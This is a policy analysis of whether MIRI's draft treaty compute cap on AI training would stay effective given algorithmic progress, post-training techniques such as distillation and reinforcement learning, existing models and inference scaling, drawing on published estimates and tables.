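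MIRI's drafters address this by banning research into better methods. Compute predicts capability well when the training method stays fixed, as it does within the Llama families and among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues post-trained identically. If a treaty could freeze methods, it would create the conditions under which a compute cap works best. The cap would then depend heavily on the research ban, which is much harder to verify than the number of chips in a building.

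## How quickly does a fixed compute limit become too loose?

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 (2020), but it scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because of better methods and data. Researchers call such gains algorithmic progress and usually express them as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's non-reasoning models that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Estimates from other methods range from a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

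A cap that stays at 10^24 FLOP therefore allows a better model every year. How long it stays useful depends on which of these rates is closest to the truth.

### Three times a year, or sixty?

MIRI cited a rate of 3x a year when it explained its thresholds. The figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with each model's size, training data and error at predicting standard collections of text. The paper then fitted the scaling law to estimate how much more each parameter and token counts for every year, as if the developer had trained a bigger model on more data. The best estimate is that the compute needed for a given error halves every 8.4 months, which is 2.7x a year. The 95% interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or roughly 2x to 6x a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),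 a review by an international group of experts, also gives 2x to 6x, but it takes the range from a 2024 study, so it adds little independent support.

Those data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training. The newer benchmark scale from Ho and colleagues extends into the era of reasoning models. In their equation for capability, the term b, which represents the quality of the training method, rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. Dividing that by 0.168, the average slope of capability against log compute, and taking the exponential implies that the compute required falls sixfold each year. The result is very sensitive to the slope. Using the slope from the Llama 2 models alone gives 4x, using the slope from the Llama 3.1 models gives 20x, and including statistical error widens the range to 1x to 50x. When the slope is shallow, scale explains little of the improvement, so the calculation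 attributes the rest to better methods.

Aaron Scher used a simpler method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, he drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute. The compute needed falls 16x a year on the median line and about 60x a year on a weighted average of the lines.

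The 60x weighted average depends heavily on one of its nine lines, which falls 30,000-fold a year. That line covers seven months of 2025 and starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of compute. Without that line, the average is about 25x. Scher's best guess is 20x, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecast that within a year somebody would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, with only 1.9 × 10^23. A critic in the comments called the method unreliable but agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up progress, and forecast 3 × 10^23 instead. Both forecasts imply that the compute needed would fall more than tenfold.

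Anson Ho, the first author of both Ho papers, has also raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's 2026 post he puts the rate at about 10x a year with post-training included, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, and acknowledges that the number is a rough guess. The cost of running models, which is only indirect evidence about training, gives a lower figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 5x to 10x a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the part due to better algorithms at 3.22x.

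Much of the spread in estimates arises because studies measure different things. Scher measured catch-up, which is how fast others can reproduce an existing capability with less compute. Catch-up is quick partly because developers can train small models on the outputs of large ones. Progress is probably slower at the frontier, where there is no better model to learn from. Treaty drafters need the catch-up rate to estimate when people could rebuild today's best models under the cap, but the frontier rate is a better guide to when someone could build the first superintelligence under it.

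### How long a limit lasts

Suppose a capability takes C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g every year. After t years it takes C / g^t. The capability fits under a limit L after

t = ln(C / L) / ln(g) years.

Training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times MIRI's cap. If algorithms become 3x more efficient each year, developers could train an equally capable model within the cap after about 5.7 years.

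| Yearly fall in required compute | Years until Grok 4's level fits under 10^24 | Years until o3's level fits under 10^24 | Years until Grok 4's level fits under 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5.7 | 3.7 | 9.8 |
| 6x | 3.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| 10x | 2.7 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 16x | 2.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| 60x | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The table has a column for o3 because Grok 4 alone makes the cap look better than it is. OpenAI's o3 has the same capability score and took less than about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the compute initially needed to reach that score was already much lower than Grok 4's total. The last column uses MIRI's Monitored Threshold, below which a developer needs no approval.

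Neither model is a superintelligence, and nobody knows what C would be for one. If C is ten times higher, the cap lasts about 2.1 years longer at 3x per year, but only about seven months longer at 60x per year.

The table also assumes that the old rate continues while the requirement falls 500-fold, which is a long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues (2024) warn against this. Their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. They also report no compelling evidence that modern methods would let extremely small models match much larger ones. *Is there "Secret Sauce'' in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found falls of up to 8,000-fold in the compute needed for modest capabilities, so a 500-fold fall is possible at that level. At the frontier, however, it attributes most of the progress to nearly 5,000-fold growth in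 compute, and only a 7.5-fold gain to algorithmic advances that developers share.

One explanation is that many algorithmic gains appear only when compute grows too. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without the main inventions of the past decade. Most of the inventions together reduced the compute needed by less than 10x. The exception was the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It needed about 8x less compute than its predecessor, the LSTM, to reach a loose error target and 29x less to reach a tighter one, and the advantage kept growing with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 compute levels, 88% of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from two changes that help more as compute rises: the transformer and a better balance between model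 size and data.

The best reply for defenders of a cap is that, if algorithmic gains depend on growing compute, the cap slows the progress that would make it too loose. Gundlach and colleagues say that regulatory limits on compute may substantially slow algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stagnate once compute stops growing. A review by a University of Chicago team, described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test, so a cap would also make the next one harder to find.

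However, Epoch AI points out that the experiments behind this reply used only 10^13 to 10^18 FLOP, while their conclusions extend to 10^23. The experiments also did not test better data or post-training. Models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Ho thinks better data explains this more easily. Scale-dependence is a good reason to expect the limit to loosen at the slower rates in the table under a working treaty, but a weak reason to expect it not to loosen at all.

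### Sudden jumps

The formula describes a smooth decline, but a new method can cause years' worth of it at once. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute.

A jump by a factor of J makes a limit too loose ln(J) / ln(g) years sooner. At 3x a year, a 7.2x jump would cut the Grok 4 estimate from 5.7 years to 3.9, and a 77x jump would cut it to 1.7. Reasoning models were probably another such jump. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes them as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Two examples since 2017 are too few to estimate how often these jumps happen, but MIRI's drafters want their halt to last for decades if necessary, and another jump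 is likely in that time.

Inspectors might not recognise an important invention, because one that looks modest in a lawful small test could turn out to help far more in a training run at the cap, or secretly above it. According to Epoch AI's reading of the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was only 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

### Lowering the limit

The obvious remedy is to update the limit. Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission update its threshold but contains no automatic formula for doing so (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). In Europe, most of the pressure is to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, because a trigger meant to select the leading models has to rise as those models grow. A cap meant to exclude a fixed capability has to fall instead.

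MIRI's draft allows such changes, but the United States and China can each veto them. If the compute needed for a given capability fell 3x a year, the cap would have to fall from 10^24 to about 4 × 10^22 in three years to keep blocking that capability. At 16x a year, it would have to fall to about 2 × 10^20, which is below even the 10^21 at which oversight begins in Miotti's draft. Each cut would restrict more harmless work, and a new limit would not affect models already trained lawfully under the old one.

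A lower cap also needs a lower limit on unregistered chips. Sixteen H100s at full speed perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, and MIRI's draft leaves clusters of that size outside monitoring. Once the cap is below that total, a group could exceed it within a year using a legal, unregistered cluster. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

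Drafters would also need to know the current rate of progress to set the new limit. Under a research ban, any continuing progress would be secret. Inspectors could observe the efficiency of declared runs, but those runs use old methods, so inspectors would learn little about what a violator could do with the same compute.

### Freezing the methods

MIRI's main answer is a research ban meant to stop the progress itself. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, states would enforce the ban through their own laws, and the coalition would check compliance through means such as interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers.

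For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would compare the submitted code with a list of approved methods. MIRI's staff expect the list to contain only methods that existed before the treaty took effect, and inspectors would flag anything newer as evidence of illegal research. They would not have to judge whether a new method is dangerous.

Even with the list, developers could still get more capability from the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce"* estimates that developers differ by up to 61x in the compute they need to reach the same capability. Some of the best methods are trade secrets that existed before any treaty. Listing them would let every state and company read them, so weaker developers could catch up without inventing anything. Leaving them off would force the companies that invented them to train with worse methods than they already have, and inspectors would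 have to recognise techniques that no one had disclosed to them.

Training data are a bigger gap. Ho argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as carefully filtered text and examples written by other models. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on such data. MIRI says its agreement would limit improvements in data quality only "to some extent". Nobody would check the data for runs below 10^22 FLOP. Inspectors would see the data for monitored runs, but they would struggle to decide whether a cleaner set of chemistry problems was an ordinary textbook or a forbidden advance.

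The same problem makes the whole ban hard to verify. A researcher can work out an idea on paper and test it on a few chips. Gundlach and colleagues' largest experiments used about a ten-thousandth of the Monitored Threshold, so counting chips would never reveal work like theirs. If important inventions need large tests, the chip rules would still catch the research that matters. Otherwise the treaty depends mainly on interviews and people reporting their colleagues.

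The ban would also hold back some useful research. Scher and colleagues say they aim it narrowly, and they accept that the agreement gives up beneficial AI capabilities. MIRI invites exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. But a method that trains a language model with less compute will often do the same for a medical model, so an exception for medical technology would not settle whether researchers may develop or publish the method. Making the cap last requires banning some work that would make ordinary AI cheaper and more energy-efficient.

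AI systems that can do research would weaken the ban further. MIRI's staff thought it plausible in 2025 that AI could carry out frontier AI research on its own within a couple of years, and they acknowledge that research restrictions would be harder to verify if many people had such systems. Interviews and whistleblowers help enforce the ban because a research project needs people who know about it. A project with two people and a few hundred copies of a model has far fewer potential witnesses. The treaty also lets everyone keep running the models they already have.

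It is unclear how much those systems could achieve without large training runs. Ho expects compute shortages to hold them back, but he still sees roughly a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year once AI research is automated. A gain that large would almost immediately bring the compute needed to reach Grok 4's level below the Monitored Threshold.

### MIRI's gamble

MIRI's staff describe their thresholds as a gamble that a superintelligence needs more compute than the treaty would allow, and they do not claim to have calculated that 10^24 FLOP is safe. Scaling laws cannot show whether the staff are right, because these laws predict a model's error for a fixed method and fixed data, and no one knows what error would correspond to a superintelligence. The staff compare the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where it is sensible to brake hard,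 so they set the thresholds well below the compute used to train the leading models.

The argument for caution is sound, but it does not show that 10^24 FLOP is cautious enough. The staff allowed for one to two years of progress before a treaty started, but they also noted that recent progress looked much faster than 3x a year. At 3x, a run of 10^24 FLOP after two years would match a run of about 9 × 10^24 at the time of the draft. At Scher's best guess of 20x, it would match a run of 4 × 10^26, close to Grok 4's total. Catch-up at that speed might not extend to capabilities beyond the existing frontier, but it would close most of the gap MIRI left between its cap and the leading models. To exclude the same capabilities in late 2027 that 10^24 FLOP excluded in late 2025, the cap would have to be about 10^23 on the slow estimate and 2.5 × 10^21 on the fast one. The lower figure is a quarter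 of the level at which MIRI's monitoring now begins.

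## How much can a model improve after its main training run?

Developers can improve a finished model, usually with very little extra compute. In 2023 Tom Davidson and colleagues argued that such improvements could raise a model's capabilities significantly without expensive retraining. They estimated that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Such a small addition hardly changes a model's FLOP total, so a rule based on the total can miss most of the gain.

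In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) reviewed the main techniques, estimated how much training compute each one saves, and proposed a legal correction for each. Their estimates are rough because, as they acknowledge, the underlying experiments had other purposes and several of the estimates rest on a handful of small models.

### Fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos compared the test scores of three families of fine-tuned models with those of the models they started from. The fine-tuning took less than 10% of the original compute in every case and often improved scores a lot, particularly on narrow tasks such as mathematics. Most researchers think that fine-tuning mainly brings out abilities a model already has. Pistillo and Villalobos mention an exception, a method called UL2R, which greatly improved results on later tasks using 0.1% to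 1% of the pre-training compute.

They worry most about a developer who trains a model to just below a legal threshold, then keeps training it on general data and calls the second stage fine-tuning. The EU AI Act mostly closes this loophole by counting cumulative training compute. President Biden's executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 would have counted it only if the starting model was already above 10^26 FLOP and the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP more.

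Regulators could not realistically count all fine-tuning. At the end of 2024 Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore propose to count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive this figure from the 2022 scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues. A model's prediction error varies by about 1% for random reasons, so a drop of 2% is the smallest that an observer can confidently call real. Since error falls roughly as compute to the power 0.15, a 2% drop takes

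0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

That calculation, which used no fine-tuning experiments, estimates how much additional ordinary training would produce a detectable improvement. It reveals little about training aimed at a particular skill. On the Llama slope from Ho and colleagues, 14.4% more compute adds about 0.02 to a model's capability score, while the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is 1.05. Reasoning training produced much larger gains with much less compute. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that the first reasoning models took only about 1.01 times as much compute to train as the models they started from. A 15% rule would have missed reasoning training, the most important post-training advance of the decade so far.

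The correction would also change few outcomes when it did apply, mainly for models already close to a threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then fine-tuned with another 40% of that amount has a total of 7 × 10^25 FLOP, still below the American threshold.

### Reinforcement learning

Reasoning models got their advantage from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known example. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, it did far better than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, on hard science and mathematics questions without much more training compute.

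After that, further gains soon require much more compute. Ord studied OpenAI's launch charts for o1 and o3, which show scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Increasing reinforcement-learning compute a hundredfold raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase raised the score from about 26% to 88%. In the middle of the range, that is roughly 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase.

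Ord estimates that a developer would need a million times more reinforcement learning to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next, which took about a hundred times more pre-training. Developers could make the early increases only because reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. Once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

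This is fairly good news for a compute limit, because developers can make only the early gains with little compute. Going much further takes enough compute for inspectors to detect. But Ord's argument relies mostly on charts from one company and on one kind of mathematics problem. It also describes the methods of 2024 and 2025, and much of it would no longer hold if reinforcement learning became more efficient.

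In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord explains why reinforcement learning is inefficient. In pre-training, a model can learn something from every token it predicts, perhaps three bits of information late in the run. In reinforcement learning on a long task, it may write more than 10,000 tokens and then learn only whether it succeeded, which is one bit at most. For tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord estimates that pre-training provides about a million times more information per FLOP. He cautions that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that the difference may matter less than it seems because learning whether a task succeeded is more useful than learning the wording of a random web comment.

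Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning greatly improves the skills a developer trains for and does little for others. Models improved so much at mathematics and software engineering because companies chose to train them on those skills, and because a program can check the answers. A program can also check whether a cyberattack succeeded. If Ord is right, a modest amount of post-training could make a model much better at hacking while barely changing its general scores or its FLOP total.

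xAI's Grok 4 had the largest known post-training run. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, puts it at about 10^26 FLOP and says it does not seem to have improved the model's performance significantly. He fairly calls this evidence inconclusive, because although Grok 4's capability score only ties o3's, xAI may have had worse methods or data than OpenAI.

### Learning from an existing model

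A developer can also save compute by reusing what another model has learned. In distillation, a large "teacher" model produces examples or answers and a smaller "student" model trains on them. The related techniques of kickstarting and reincarnation use already trained agents to speed up the training of new ones.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reuse saves up to about 10x in training compute. The evidence behind the number is a mixture:

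- Microsoft's Orca learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, with about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and DistilBERT is 40% smaller.
- MiniMA took 50 times less compute than its teacher, the smallest Llama 2 model.
- A kickstarted agent matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps.
- Reincarnated agents needed 10 to 15 times less compute to match their predecessors and 2 to 5 times less to surpass them.

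Most of the language-model figures show how small or cheap the student was, but not whether it was as good as its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos assume that it was. Their one plot that compares distilled and ordinary language models at equal performance shows a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. Tenfold is therefore a reasonable upper estimate but too high as a central one, at least for the models in their sample.

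Pistillo and Villalobos say that neither the executive order nor the EU AI Act addresses reuse. The recital that explains the Act's total does mention the generation of synthetic data. That would seem to cover the compute a teacher model uses to write examples, but the compute used to train the teacher is still not counted. Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer who trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student.

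They suggested regulating every student model whose teacher was above the threshold, or dividing the threshold by ten for reused models. The second option would have set the threshold for those models at 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in Europe. Fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024, so they thought the extra work would be manageable. They also noted that six people had built Orca, and that the number of developers could grow a lot.

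Both corrections are harder to apply to a treaty with a cap. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so the student's training counts but the teacher's work does not. With the full tenfold saving, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that normally takes 10^25. Inspectors could refuse data written by a stronger model in monitored runs, but they see no data from runs below 10^22 FLOP, where a student could be as good as an ordinary model trained with 10^23. A flat ban on learning from large models would be hard to enforce because the internet already contains a lot of text written by them.

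### Adding parameters and adding tools

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model. The enlarged model learns faster than a model of the same size trained from scratch, because part of it is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate, based on half a dozen papers, that this saves 20% to 76% of compute. Nearly all the experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, such as BERT-Base and GPT2-Medium. The 76% figure comes from an image model, and the same method saved 39% on BERT-Base.

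Even if the whole range holds for large models, expansion is a small problem. Savings of 20% to 76% are equivalent to having 1.25 to 4.2 times as much compute, which ordinary algorithmic progress at 3x a year delivers in about 2.5 to 16 months. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the American threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^25 to be safe. Under MIRI's draft, the extra training would normally count as post-training, which has a lower limit, unless the developer persuaded inspectors that the enlarged model was a new one.

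Tools and surrounding software, often called scaffolding, are a bigger omission. Scaffolding might let a model search the web, run code, keep notes or check its own work. Pistillo and Villalobos name it as a source of uncounted gain but give no estimate. The gain can be large. For example, better scaffolding nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on fixing real software bugs. Building scaffolding takes no training compute, so a FLOP limit doesn't count it.

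Laws also handle this badly. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the EU AI Act's rules apply to "models", while the risk may increasingly come from the systems and agents that people build with them. Senate Bill 1047 was an exception, because it would have covered a large model combined with other software as a derivative of that model. MIRI's draft excludes anything that leaves a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, from its definition of the methods used to create frontier models.

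| Technique | Biden's executive order | EU AI Act | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Unclear | Counted | Counted, with a separate limit |
| Distillation | Not addressed | Student's training, and probably the writing of its examples | Student's training only |
| Expansion | Unclear | Probably counted | Counted, normally as post-training |
| Tools and software | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

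### What the Post-training Threshold would stop

MIRI's separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is the only one in any of these rules that directly covers improvement after the main training run. Whether it is low enough depends on how much compute developers use for post-training, which few of them publish.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, roughly 20% of the cost of pre-training the base model. R1's benchmark scores were very similar to o1's. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports Epoch's figures of about 10^23 FLOP for the reasoning phase of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 10^20 for that of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Reasoning training typically took 10^23 to 10^24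 FLOP at that time.

The best available estimate of the compute used for o1's reinforcement learning is about 4 × 10^23 FLOP. This assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o, which took an estimated 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and that reinforcement learning added 1%.

| Model | Reasoning training (FLOP) | Compared with MIRI's limit of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | under 10^20 | over 1,000 times below |
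| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10^23 | at the limit |
| o1 | perhaps 4 × 10^23 | 4 times above |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 | 6 times above |
| Grok 4 | about 10^26 | 1,000 times above |

These models are all from 2024 and 2025. Developers of the closed frontier models of 2026 appear to have published nothing comparable, and post-training has probably grown since.

The limit would have meaningfully restricted the methods of early 2025. It would have forbidden the run that produced R1, and probably the one that produced o1. Based on Ord's slope, a developer who stopped at 10^23 FLOP would score about 12 percentage points lower on AIME than one who used R1's 6 × 10^23, and about 45 points lower than one who could make good use of Grok 4's 10^26.

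The limit would not stop developers from reaching the same ability with less compute. Phi-4-reasoning used so little compute partly because it trained heavily on material that other AI systems had written. MIRI's draft would allow a repeat of that training without approval. Algorithmic progress would also let developers do more within the limit. If reinforcement learning became 3x more efficient every year, a run equivalent to R1's would need less than 7 × 10^22 FLOP after two years, which is about when MIRI expected a treaty to start.

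The limit is also much tighter for some models than for others. It allows 10^23 FLOP, which is about 3% of the compute used for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.02% of the compute used for Grok 4. If fine-tuning normally takes up to 1% of pre-training compute, almost any ordinary fine-tuning of DeepSeek-V3 would be legal, while some routine work on Grok 4 would be banned. The limit would first affect companies that need to fix faults in very large models, while anyone adapting a mid-sized open model for hacking or persuasion might never come near it. Developers also use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and a user who has the parameters can train those refusals away with little compute.

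Whether a run breaks the limit can depend on how its compute is measured. Nvidia's reasoning phase used 140,000 hours on H100 chips. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 5 × 10^23 operations. Epoch's estimate is a fifth of that, presumably because the chips were far from fully used. An inspector working from chip-hours would therefore conclude that the run broke the limit, while one counting operations would find it right at the limit. MIRI's draft uses operations, but chip-hours are easiest for an outsider to check.

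The other problem is that the draft limits each run without saying that successive runs on the same model add up. Ten runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each would need no approval but would total nearly the full threshold, and a hundred would total nearly 10^24. The EU's "cumulative" wording avoids this, as does the proposal by Pistillo and Villalobos to count fine-tuning in the aggregate, and negotiators could copy either. A running total would be simple to keep for a closed model, but thousands of people may each train someone else's version of an open model a little further, and no one would know the total. A developer could also have a model solve problems during ordinary use, keep the successful attempts and train on those, so that most of the compute would count as inference.

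### The models people already have

The models that already exist when the treaty begins are a larger gap than any of these techniques. If a developer could combine the full tenfold saving from distillation with the full fourfold saving from expansion, a legal run of 10^24 FLOP would be equivalent to one of about 4 × 10^25. Grok 4 was trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than ten times as much, and under MIRI's draft people could keep using it.

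Scher and colleagues allow this because no treaty can recall published parameters. That reason holds for open models but not for closed ones. The strongest models run in data centres that belong to a few companies and would be inspected under the treaty, so states could restrict those models. MIRI's draft leaves them unrestricted because MIRI staff believed in November 2025 that the leading models were not "yet dangerous in the relevant sense".

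Scher and colleagues describe two situations in which controls on training would no longer be enough. In one, somebody has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by being run. In the other, a model can do much of the work of AI development, and so find more efficient algorithms that make up for the limits on hardware. Either situation would also require controls on inference, which they say would be more invasive. Their draft does not contain such controls.

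MIRI had doubts about its own judgement at the time. Its staff noted that AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological and chemical weapons. They mentioned anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up work inside the companies. They also warned that tests often miss some of what a model can do, so a model can look safer than it is.

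The judgement is harder to defend for misuse than it was in 2025. AISI has since measured some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability, and general models have also outperformed PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting in its tests. Neither result proves that any model could cause a catastrophe, but that lack of proof is not enough evidence for a treaty to assume existing models are harmless.

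The judgement holds up better for loss of control, because the draft sets a much higher bar by defining superintelligence as an AI that could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. None of the tests above comes close to showing that ability. A model can seriously help criminals and still be far from what MIRI's drafters most want to prevent, and a treaty could reasonably leave criminal misuse to other laws. The exception is AI research, because a model that is harmless by itself could still help someone find the methods to reach superintelligence under the cap.

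The draft's permission covers whatever models exist when the treaty takes effect, so the 2025 judgement would have to be made again for models built after MIRI's staff wrote it. Negotiations between large states rarely stay secret for long, and a developer who expects a cap has a strong reason to finish its largest run first. Negotiators could remove that incentive by choosing an earlier cut-off, such as the day talks are announced, and treating anything trained after it as a new model. They could also restrict the strongest closed models directly. If open models continue to trail by about half a year, this would keep the most capable systems out of general use, but people would still have any models they had already downloaded.

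## Can more computing at the time of use replace a larger training run?

People can get better answers from a finished model by letting it do more computation on each question. Researchers call this inference scaling. It adds nothing to a model's training compute, so it doesn't count toward the legal thresholds or MIRI's cap. Under MIRI's draft, people could use it on small models trained legally after the treaty began and on the far larger models they already had.

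### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a calculation that runs through the whole model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) estimates that this takes about two FLOP per parameter. Training takes about six per parameter for each token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters, which might take 10^24 FLOP to train, therefore needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP to write a token. A thousand-token answer takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, one five-billionth of the training compute. Even if a user used many times that amount, it would still be a very small fraction of the training compute.

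A model can use the extra computation to reason for longer, as reasoning models such as o1 do, or to make many separate attempts, from which a program, a majority vote or another model picks the answer. In the persuasion experiments, GPT-4o chose among the laptop-sized model's replies. On many tasks, each tenfold increase in inference compute raises accuracy by about the same amount until the gains run out.

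Repeated attempts help most when a correct answer is easy to recognise. If a model solves a problem on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Repeated attempts are useful for writing computer programs because a developer can run each program and see whether it works. A hacker also knows whether a break-in succeeded, although failed attempts may alert the defender. But more attempts won't help if the model's chance of success is zero, and they add little if nobody can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

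### How much training compute can inference replace?

Ord argues that inference scaling could undermine compute thresholds in two ways. People could use more inference when they run a model, or a developer could use more during training to write better examples for the next model. In his example of the first, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times the ordinary inference compute.

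That example depends on how much training compute extra inference can replace. Villalobos and Atkinson's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) estimated that using 10 to 100 times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by about a factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their warning that the tradeoff varies too much between techniques and subjects to give a precise general figure. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's paper, suggests as a rule of thumb that ten times more inference is equivalent to about five times more training. By that rule, 10,000 times the inference is equivalent to about 630 times the training, compared with the thousand in Ord's example.

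According to Pistillo and Villalobos, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute replaces about 100 times more training compute on most tasks, after which the gains level off. In mathematics and coding the gains continue much further, and 100,000 to a million times more inference replaces 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. Part of their evidence is that giving a coding model ten times as many attempts improved its results on a mathematics benchmark as much as five times the training compute would have.

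The last column of the table shows, at each rate, how much extra inference a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's cap allows, would need to match one trained with 10^26 FLOP.

| Estimate | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces | Extra inference for 10^24 to match 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Atkinson | 10x to 100x | 10x | 100x to 10,000x |
| Forethought's rule of thumb | 10x | 5x | about 700x |
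| Pistillo and Villalobos, most tasks | 100x to 1,000x | about 100x | 100x to 1,000x |
| Pistillo and Villalobos, mathematics and coding | 100,000x to 1,000,000x | 1,000x to 10,000x | about 300x to 10,000x |
| Ruiloba Portilla, one benchmark | 14x (in tokens) | 10x | about 200x |

### Ruiloba Portilla's test on newer models

The last row comes from *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), which used newer models to examine whether inference scaling defeats MIRI's thresholds. The study was a project for MIRI's fellowship programme, with a MIRI mentor, but its views are the author's alone.

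Ruiloba Portilla combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. The main analysis covered four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the AIME mathematics competition, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard questions written by experts) and a test of reasoning over long documents. For each benchmark, Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by how many tokens the models wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each band. Other versions grouped the models by training compute and by the half-year of their release.

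Scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off for models from every period. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. Newer models also scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks their scores peaked at a higher number of tokens. The gain from each additional token showed no consistent trend over time.

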